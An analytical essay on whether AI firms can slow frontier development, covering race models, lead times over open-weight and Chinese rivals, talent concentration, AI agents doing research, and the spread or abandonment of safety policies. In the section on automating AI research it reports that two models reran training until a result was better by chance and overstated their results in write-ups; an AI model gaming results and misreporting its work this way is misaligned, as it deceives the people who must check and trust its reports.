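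The calibration has a different problem when risk is low. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push firms past 50 per cent even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. Those figures don't estimate the risk of a full-speed takeoff, which should be higher, but anyone who thinks the takeoff risk is in a similar range cannot use this calibration.

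These results also depend on safety knowledge growing with time. If it did not, delay would only prolong firms' exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow them. The results are more robust when takeoff is longer. If takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the common rule extends it to 84 months and reduces the risk to 4 per cent.

Finally, each firm in Gan's model chooses a fixed research share. Firms therefore can't respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too, which is what sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan may therefore understate what a leader could achieve by slowing down first.

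### How much time a leader can buy

A simpler calculation, which needs no estimate of hazard, shows that a leader that pauses can delay the frontier by at most its lead over the next developer, if other developers keep to their own schedules whatever the leader does. Suppose the leader reaches each level of capability L months before the next developer. If it pauses for less than L months, it delays the frontier by the length of the pause. If it stops for good, the next developer reaches every later level L months after the leader would have.

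When some firms slow down, what matters is their lead over the nearest developer that keeps going. A single American firm may have a very short lead. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) observes that AI firms change places on the leaderboards monthly. If all the firms with the best proprietary models paused together, the nearest developers still going would probably be those that release open-weight models.

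Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a common index of test scores to measure how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese firm Moonshot, had 337, a score that a proprietary model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4.

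Other measures give longer leads. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its capability index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a wider gap in hacking and other security skills. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. So open models' scores on public tests may overstate their ability. Raschka notes that the leading firms may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make their real lead longer.

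On these figures, the leading firms could together gain between three and ten months. That is far less than the 51 months that Gan's common rule adds to takeoff, but it would be long enough for several rounds of safety testing. A leader can also use its lead to work more slowly over a longer period. If a follower were due to finish takeoff four months after the leader, the leader could halve its research share and, on Gan's figures, still finish at about the same time as the follower.

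Chinese developers would probably struggle to go much further once they had caught up, because they have much less computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye project that the Chinese site will remain far behind until at least 2028. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's total computing capacity and leads in models by six to nine months.

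### The case that restraint hands the lead to others

A careful firm that slows down may let a careless one win the race. Suppose a careful leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning against a single rival. The leader would cause a catastrophe 10 per cent of the time if it won, and the rival 30 per cent of the time. The overall risk of catastrophe is 16 per cent. If the leader slows down, halving its risk to 5 per cent but cutting its chance of winning to 40 per cent, the overall risk rises to 20 per cent.

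In this example, restraint reduces the overall risk only if the leader keeps at least a 56 per cent chance of winning. If the rival's risk were 10 per cent, the same as the leader's before it slowed down, restraint would reduce the overall risk however often the leader lost. The argument against slowing down therefore depends on the rival being more careless than the leader, and it is stronger when the difference is larger. Gan's model cannot be used to test this argument because its three firms are equally careful.

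In Washington, the rival is usually China, and the worry extends to who would control the technology. According to Arbel and Tokson, Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused for safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users. The concern is bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

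Anthropic, which supports pacing AI development, has also urged policymakers to help democracies secure a large lead in AI by 2028. It called for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and for action against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. It said such a lead would make it easier to work with Chinese experts on safety. The lead would then be useful for restraint as well as for power, because a country far ahead can slow down without falling behind.

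The case for racing is strongest if a short lead could become permanent, as Leopold Aschenbrenner warned. An AI that can improve itself might extend its developer's lead with every improvement. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would become permanent, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow such a system, giving rivals time to begin improving their own. If they are wrong, a few months of restraint at a critical time could decide who controls the technology.

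### Followers that learn from the leader

The lead-time calculation assumes that followers keep to their own schedules. Arbel and Tokson argue that much of a follower's progress comes from the leader. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Followers can also learn from a product whose maker keeps the method secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

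If followers rely on this kind of help, a slower leader slows them too. Suppose a follower's own research moves at half the leader's full speed, and each month it also copies an eighth of the gap between them. When the leader races, the gap settles at four months of full-speed progress, where copying supplies the other half of the follower's speed. If the leader slows to three quarters of full speed, the gap shrinks to two months of full-speed progress. Both then move at the slower pace, with the leader still ahead. The leader would lose its lead only if it slowed below the follower's own research speed. A follower that started four months behind but could move at full speed without copying would catch up with the slowed leader in 16 months and then overtake it.

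How long a pause delays the frontier depends most on how fast the follower advances on its own, which Parrack (2026) roughly estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* A leading American firm has about 3.5 times the computing power of a leading Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A Chinese firm that caught up would then advance at a little over half the American firm's speed. If the leading American firms paused for a year with a lead of three months, and Chinese firms took three months to catch up, the frontier would advance by just under five months' worth of progress that year instead of twelve. That is a delay of about seven months, more than twice the lead.

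Parrack argues that American firms can limit research while continuing to sell the models they have. Parrack puts the overall American advantage in computing power at nine to one, and thinks it would let the United States use far more AI even if a rival country's models were just as good. Slower research might also avoid setbacks like the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026. A pause would also give firms time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise erase much of their lead overnight.

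The evidence that followers copy leaders is good, but it does not show how fast they would move without a leader to copy. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, which could mean that DeepSeek learned a great deal from OpenAI or that it was already close. Arbel and Tokson themselves write that o1 shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese firms could innovate instead of following. They also name technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and people who change employers.

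Recent restrictions may make followers less dependent on leaders. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Chinese firms had kept close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models, and that in November the US government and AI firms moved to block all three. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result. If the restrictions work, a leader that slowed down would no longer slow its followers by giving them less to copy. But the followers would already be slower, so the leader would have more time before they caught up.

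China could offset some of its disadvantage by pooling its computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that a fivefold American advantage in computing power might produce a lead of only three to six months, because many firms and other uses share the chips and the lead depends on how much computing power goes into a single project. In its scenario, China concentrates more of its computing power in one national effort. Such a project could do research much faster than any Chinese firm does now, which would leave American firms much less room to slow down without losing their lead.

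Copying matters less when only one American firm slows down. Its nearest rivals have comparable computing power and their own research programmes, so they could keep most of their speed without its work to copy. The time gained is therefore limited to roughly the length of the firm's lead, unless its rivals choose to slow down too or it has something they cannot quickly replace.

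## Whether concentrated talent lets a few firms set the pace

A firm's staff may be its hardest asset to replace. Few people have trained a frontier model, and some of what they know is unpublished. If most of them work for a few firms, those firms might slow the whole field by holding back, even when rivals have plenty of money and chips. The staff might also slow it themselves by refusing to work on more capable models.

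### A simple production function

Suppose research speed depends on two inputs,

speed = Tᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ,

where T is the share of the world's frontier talent at work on a project, C is its share of the computing power, and a, between 0 and 1, measures how much talent matters. A single project with all the talent and all the computing power has a speed of 1.

Setting a = 0.5 makes the two inputs equally important. Nobody has measured a directly, but 0.5 fits Parrack's rough estimate that 3.5 times the computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9.

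If firms holding 60 per cent of the talent withdraw, and the remaining developers pool their staff and get the use of all the chips, their combined speed is 0.4^0.5, or about 63 per cent of the original. It would be 48 per cent if talent mattered more (a = 0.8) and 83 per cent if it mattered less (a = 0.2). At a = 0.5, three quarters of the talent would have to withdraw to halve the speed.

Firms that hold back can also withhold their chips. If the withdrawing firms had 60 per cent of the computing power and left it idle, the remaining firms would progress at 40 per cent of the original speed, whatever the value of a. Staff who walk out leave the chips behind, so they can slow research less than their employers can.

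### Separate firms, leaked ideas and departing staff

The figure of 63 per cent compares one pooled project with another, but real firms race separately, and the frontier moves at the speed of the fastest. If five equal firms each have a fifth of the talent and a fifth of the chips, each has a speed of 0.2. If three of them stop, 60 per cent of the talent has withdrawn, but the other two continue at 0.2 and the frontier does not slow. If those two could also rent the idle chips, each would have half of all the chips and would move 58 per cent faster than before.

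Withdrawal slows the frontier more when the strongest firms stop. In an example where four firms hold 35, 25, 20 and 20 per cent of both inputs, the top two together hold 60 per cent. If they stop, the frontier stands still until the other two catch up, then moves at 57 per cent of its old speed.

Ideas also pass between firms. Suppose each firm benefits from all of its own talent and a fraction of its rivals'. With five equal firms and half of all ideas leaking, a firm's effective talent is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. When three firms stop, that falls to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the remaining firms slow to 71 per cent of their earlier speed. If all ideas leak, they slow to 63 per cent, the same as in the pooled example. A firm that stops therefore slows its rivals more when ideas are shared freely.

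When a firm stops, its staff may keep developing AI elsewhere. If half of them join the two firms still racing, the result changes again. The table gives the frontier's speed after three of the five firms stop, as a percentage of its earlier speed, assuming a = 0.5 and the chips stay where they are.

| Ideas that leak between firms | No staff move | Half the staff move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 132% |
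| Half | 71% | 94% |
| All | 63% | 84% |

If no ideas leak between firms, restraint by three firms makes the frontier move faster, because it concentrates talent in the two that continue. If half of all ideas leak, restraint no longer slows the frontier once two thirds of the three firms' staff have moved to the other two. The people most eager to build more capable systems have the most reason to leave, which makes heavy staff losses more likely. They would have less reason to leave a firm that slowed down without stopping.

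### Where researchers work and how often they move

Conference papers give a rough picture of where AI talent is concentrated. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, uses papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to track where researchers work. In 2022, 42 per cent of the researchers it placed in the top fifth of the field worked in the United States, down from 59 per cent in 2019. China's share had risen from 11 to 28 per cent. Among the top 2 per cent, 57 per cent worked in the United States and 12 per cent in China. These figures are several years old, and they undercount researchers at frontier firms, which publish little of their best work.

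On these numbers, China lacks chips more than researchers. It had about two thirds as many top-fifth researchers as the United States, and by Dan Wang's estimate it has a seventh of the computing power. With a = 0.5, the talent gap alone would leave China at 82 per cent of American speed, and the chip gap alone at 38 per cent. Chinese firms also don't depend on people trained in America. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked only in China. American firms that held back could keep their own staff out of the race, but their Chinese rivals would still have researchers.

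Within the United States, researchers change employers easily. California, where most frontier firms are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. That summer, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence laboratory, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up formed by former OpenAI employees, returned to OpenAI. Some recruits prefer a careful employer, so a firm that shows restraint can gain researchers as well as lose them.

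Firms might offer such pay even if chips were scarce too, because a researcher who makes $10 billion of computing power 1 per cent more productive is worth $100 million. The pay therefore doesn't prove that talent is the scarcest input. The offers went to a small number of people, which suggests that firms think talent is concentrated in individuals as well as in companies. If a tenth of a firm's staff supplied half of its effective talent, their departure alone would cut the firm's speed by 29 per cent.

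### Staff acting together

OpenAI's employees used this kind of power in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within a week. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and had the chips they would need. Employees who wanted AI development to slow down could not make the same threat, because they would be continuing that development at a rival. They would have to stop working and give up their pay.

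Researchers would also face their own commons problem, because if one of 1,000 equally important researchers quits, the firm's speed falls by only 0.05 per cent when a = 0.5. A pledge that took effect only once several hundred colleagues had signed would reduce this problem, but the firm could still hire replacements from rivals without such a pledge. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition did not threaten to stop work.

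Even senior researchers face this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily in September 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that, at the same time, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research. Pachocki also asked for mandatory safety rules, which would bind the firms that might otherwise hire his colleagues.

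### What happened when science lost its leading people

Historians and economists have better evidence on the loss of top scientists than of AI researchers. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect academics from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed some university buildings. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended much on how productive a department was likely to become, so *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses them to compare the value of people with that of facilities. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), compared with 0.05 for losing 10 per cent of its physical capital. The dismissals continued to reduce output after the effect of the bombing had faded.

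The dismissals did harm more by lowering the quality of the people departments hired afterwards than by depriving the remaining scientists of good colleagues. Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that those who stayed became less productive when colleagues in their own department were dismissed, even very good ones. An AI firm that lost its best researchers might likewise hire weaker ones afterwards, and the full damage would take years to appear.

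Losing a star does reduce close collaborators' output, though only moderately. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. Using 5,267 pairs of star and collaborator, they compared the stars' co-authors with similar scientists whose own eminent co-authors had lived. After a star died, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. It fell most among those who worked on the same topics as the star. Co-authors of stars with good connections to funding bodies lost no more than others did, so the co-authors had probably lost a source of ideas rather than a patron. This helps to explain Waldinger's result, because colleagues in the same department may work on quite different topics.

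A research field can lose a leader without slowing down. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the narrow subfields of 452 star scientists who died with matched subfields whose stars survived. After a star's death, the star's collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. Because these outsiders had already been writing roughly nine tenths of the papers, their gain made up for the loss within five years. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

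The newcomers mostly came from other fields, and their extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and his co-authors found little sign that the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. Fewer entered fields where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or controlled funding and publication. If AI worked the same way, a leading laboratory that withdrew would make room for others, some of whom might do better work than the laboratory's former partners.

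Frontier AI requires much more expensive equipment than these fields. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to "big science", such as particle physics, where capital needs can reduce a field to a handful of large teams. A biologist from a neighbouring field can start with a grant and a laboratory, while a newcomer to frontier AI needs a very large number of chips. The same difference weakens Waldinger's comparison. The London School of Economics (LSE) noted in a summary of his research that science now relies far more on expensive equipment, so it is unclear how much the historical results can inform present policy. High equipment costs therefore make outsiders slower to replace a leader that withdraws, but this may be because the outsiders lack chips, and not only because they lack people.

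### What happened where the scientists went

Some of the dismissed Germans went to the United States, where physicists among them later helped build the atomic bomb. The chemists left a clearer statistical record because chemists patent much of what they invent. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, identified 26 dismissed chemistry professors who became professionally active in America. They then compared American patents from 1920 to 1970 in the 60 technical classes where émigrés had patented with those in 106 classes where only other German or Austrian academic chemists had.

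After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, or anti-Semitic employers might have kept them out of the best ones. To allow for this, Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which the chemists had not chosen with American prospects in mind. The estimate rose to 71 per cent, but it shrank when they allowed each class to continue its earlier trend, so the exact size is uncertain.

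The increase in patenting came from people new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established American inventors in the classes did not become more productive. People who had co-invented with an émigré became especially active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s. The émigrés' influence therefore went far beyond their own work, but it took years to spread.

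An influx of talent does not always help. Moser and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Borjas and Doran of Soviet mathematicians who emigrated to the United States. American mathematicians in the same fields published less after the émigrés arrived, possibly because the two groups competed for a fixed number of journal pages and other resources. An AI firm that hired hundreds of researchers from a restrained rival might have the same trouble, because new and existing staff would compete for the same chips.

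When researchers leave a restrained firm for a rival, the rival's gain undermines restraint more than the firm's loss does. German departments that lost chemists produced less, but the chemists' knowledge reached American inventors who had never worked in the field. Similarly, a rival that hires researchers driven away by a firm's restraint gains their work and may also become better at training and attracting others. Researchers who stay at the restrained firm, or leave frontier research altogether, don't give rivals these benefits.

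### Whether chips are the tighter limit

In the production function, chips can make up for missing people at any level of staffing. Real research may be less flexible. Suppose a firm has 100 researchers but only 60 blocks of chips, and each experiment needs one of each. The firm could lose 30 researchers and still run 60 experiments, but losing 60 would cut the number to 40, a fall of a third. Where chips are the tighter limit, a firm can lose much of its talent before it slows down.

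A natural experiment at OpenAI suggests that its chips are in short supply. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in the following week. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so they evidently had many more experiments waiting than they could run.

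The episode lasted only a week and covered only part of one firm's research, but it still matters for partial restraint. If a developer stops one line of capability work, its staff and chips are likely to move to another, unless the developer also decides what they may do instead. OpenAI drew much the same lesson, writing that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use restricted computing power.

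OpenAI also called computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the firm's supply of chips had also grown greatly, so the figures can't separate the effect of more chips from that of better tools. Talent still matters when chips are scarce, because someone has to choose which experiments to run.

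### AI systems as researchers

By late 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, were doing a good deal of the research that arguments about scarce talent assume people do. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at list prices, and by October this had reached $2,400, which agrees with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

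Agents also succeed more often. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise.

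In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so adding agents is equivalent to increasing staff by two-thirds. The trade was hypothetical, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the firm's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude itself. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.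 METR had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and The Rundown AI notes that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

Inventing a new method is harder for AI than carrying out a defined task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to devise a new way of improving a trained model. They compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. After adjusting for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

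Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they overstated the results in their write-ups, so a person had to check everything. Even GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which showed signs of having memorised the human method, did not fully match it. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though they found recent progress exceptionally fast. They tested only one research problem, and both firms have since released stronger models.

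People still do the parts of the work that matter most for leverage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, reports that people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI researchers complained about agents' judgement, and when they sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to humans. They also credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with helping to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the division of labour is already shifting.

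How much a walkout would slow a firm depends on whether its agents can work without the people who left. Suppose 100 researchers direct agents that together do as much work as the researchers, and 60 of the researchers quit. If each agent needs its own researcher, the firm loses 60 per cent of its labour and moves at 63 per cent of its former speed, as before. If the agents can carry on alone, labour falls only from the equivalent of 200 researchers to 140, and the firm moves at 84 per cent of its former speed. If the agents did nine times as much work as the original 100 researchers and needed no direction, the firm would move at 97 per cent of its former speed.

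The leverage of a few senior researchers may rise before it falls. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. If choosing what to try is one of them, a small group with good judgement could direct most of a firm's research, and losing them would set the firm back more than it does now. Agents can already do the coding and troubleshooting that junior staff do, so junior staff would have less power to slow the work.

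Once AI agents can also choose the projects and check the results, a firm can get more research done by adding computing power instead of staff. A firm's restraint would then matter mainly because it kept the firm's chips out of the race, and staff could do little by withholding their work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Employees who hope to slow frontier development by withholding their work may have only until about then to do so.

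## Whether one firm's limits spread to its rivals or are undercut

Researchers who choose an employer partly for its safety norms put pressure on the firms they turn down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on this pressure in his argument that a careful firm can pull its rivals towards better practice, which he calls a "race to the top". But a limit can also cost a firm money or slow it down. A rival may then profit by doing what the firm refuses to do, and the firm may drop the limit.

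### The race to the top

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes three ways for good practice to spread. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that a firm publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives other firms a reason to adopt the same practices. When a firm publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can oversee the whole industry better.

He gives the most detail about hiring. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

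Amodei wants a firm to show that a good practice is possible and let competition for staff and customers spread it. He is not arguing that careful firms should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that setting an example works best for the leading firm, though firms further back have some influence, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. A leader trying to spread good practice therefore adds to the haste that makes good practice harder to maintain.

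In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad trade-off. He argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice, and he thinks even Anthropic's practice is far from adequate. Since Amodei accepts that a firm can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

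Amodei has an interest in this account being true, and he does not name the practices or the rivals. The account fits SignalFire's finding that engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but pay and career prospects could also explain those moves. Rivals' actions after a firm adopted a limit are better evidence.

### When a rival gains by copying

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out what makes competing firms more likely to take care. All three were at OpenAI at the time. They used a game with two firms, like the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt described earlier. A firm gets a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless and d if both are careless. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care is the better choice when

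pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Five conditions therefore favour care:

- High trust: p is high.
- Shared upside: a is high, so both gain a lot from mutual care.
- Low exposure: b is high, so a firm loses little if its rival does not follow.
- Low advantage: c is low, so a firm gains little by exploiting a careful rival.
- Shared downside: d is low, so mutual carelessness is bad for both.

In the earlier stag hunt, a was 3, b was 0, c was 2 and d was 1, and a firm needed to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would show restraint before doing so itself. Raising a to 4, lowering c to 1, or setting either b or d to 0.5 would each reduce this threshold to 33 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, where c was 4, a firm did better by not showing restraint even if it was certain that its rival would.

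A race to the top could change the prisoner's dilemma even if the firms don't trust each other. Suppose that when only one firm is careful, it draws staff and customers worth r from its careless rival. The careful firm gets r instead of 0, and the careless one gets 4 − r instead of 4. Care costs a firm 1 in this game, so if r is more than 1, each firm does better by being careful whatever the other does. A careless firm can win back its staff and customers by copying the limit, and after that neither firm gains by dropping it.

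By this reasoning, a limit spreads when a firm gains more from the people who value the limit than it loses by adopting it. If an important customer wants the limit removed, r is negative and the dilemma gets worse.

For many safety measures r is probably small, because customers can rarely see them. Askell and colleagues write that even a developer may struggle to measure how safe its model is. Like AI developers, drug companies gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally abandon safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have made safety failures expensive for drug companies.

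Industries can also set their own rules, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally rate the US nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear body works with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions, which may be why it does better.

Askell and colleagues also warn that when an agreement is vague, it may be unclear whether a firm has broken it. The safety policies that AI firms began to publish four years later had this problem.

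### The spread of frontier safety policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left most of the higher ones for later.

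Anthropic's policy was partly meant to get other firms to adopt something similar. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing for such policies. Days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to produce their own. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much of the change was due to Anthropic's example and how much to government pressure.

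Some companies also copied a specific safeguard. Anthropic built classifiers to meet its level 3 standard, which it activated in May 2025. These programs check what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Other developers have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. A firm loses little by adding such a filter, because Anthropic found the cost of its level 3 safeguards reasonable and few legitimate customers need instructions for a weapon.

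Governments then began to turn the voluntary practice into law. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A rival can no longer save money by having no framework, so a firm gains less from being the only careless one. But a firm can meet these requirements without promising to stop training a dangerous model.

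The political scientist Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic supports only regulation that gives it an advantage, such as a mandate for the testing and auditing it already does. A firm that already follows a limit does have a commercial reason to want its rivals to follow it too. That could help spread good practice, but it gives the firm no reason to seek limits it does not yet meet.

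### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy also required it to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. This was the policy's most demanding commitment, because the company could lose its lead during a pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. It also promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The public gets more information about the risks, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop development.

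Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Models could pass most of its quick biology tests, but passing did not prove they were dangerous, so the results were ambiguous. Longer laboratory studies had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available before the studies ended. The federal government had also done little about AI safety, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

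Anthropic also cited its rivals' conduct as a reason. Semafor reported that an executive at the company told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Competition also made the ambiguous tests harder to deal with, since a firm without close rivals could wait for a laboratory study to finish before training its next model.

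In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust the safeguards in its framework if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. A clause like this makes it easier for a firm to adopt a limit, because the firm is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals do not follow. But if every firm has such a clause, a single careless developer could give all the others a reason to loosen their safeguards.

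Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy if other developers did not make similar commitments, though some outsiders thought its promise to pause was binding. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was giving up on hard commitments, but that admitting this openly was better than quietly breaking them later. By July 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4. Rivals have little reason to rely on a firm's limits in deciding how fast to go when the firm can rewrite them this easily.

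### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Military contracts are a harder test of a firm's limits, because the customer may pay more for a model without those limits. In 2018, Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. After employees protested and several resigned, Google decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). The same year, it pledged not to pursue AI for weapons or surveillance.

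After Google withdrew, the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other firms. By late 2019, the press was reporting that Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over Google's role. Maven is now a Palantir system that military staff use with commercial AI models. Google's withdrawal kept its own staff out of the work but did not end it. It may have delayed the project, though by how much is unclear.

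In February 2025, Google also dropped its pledge to exclude weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership," according to The Next Web. OpenAI had already removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024.

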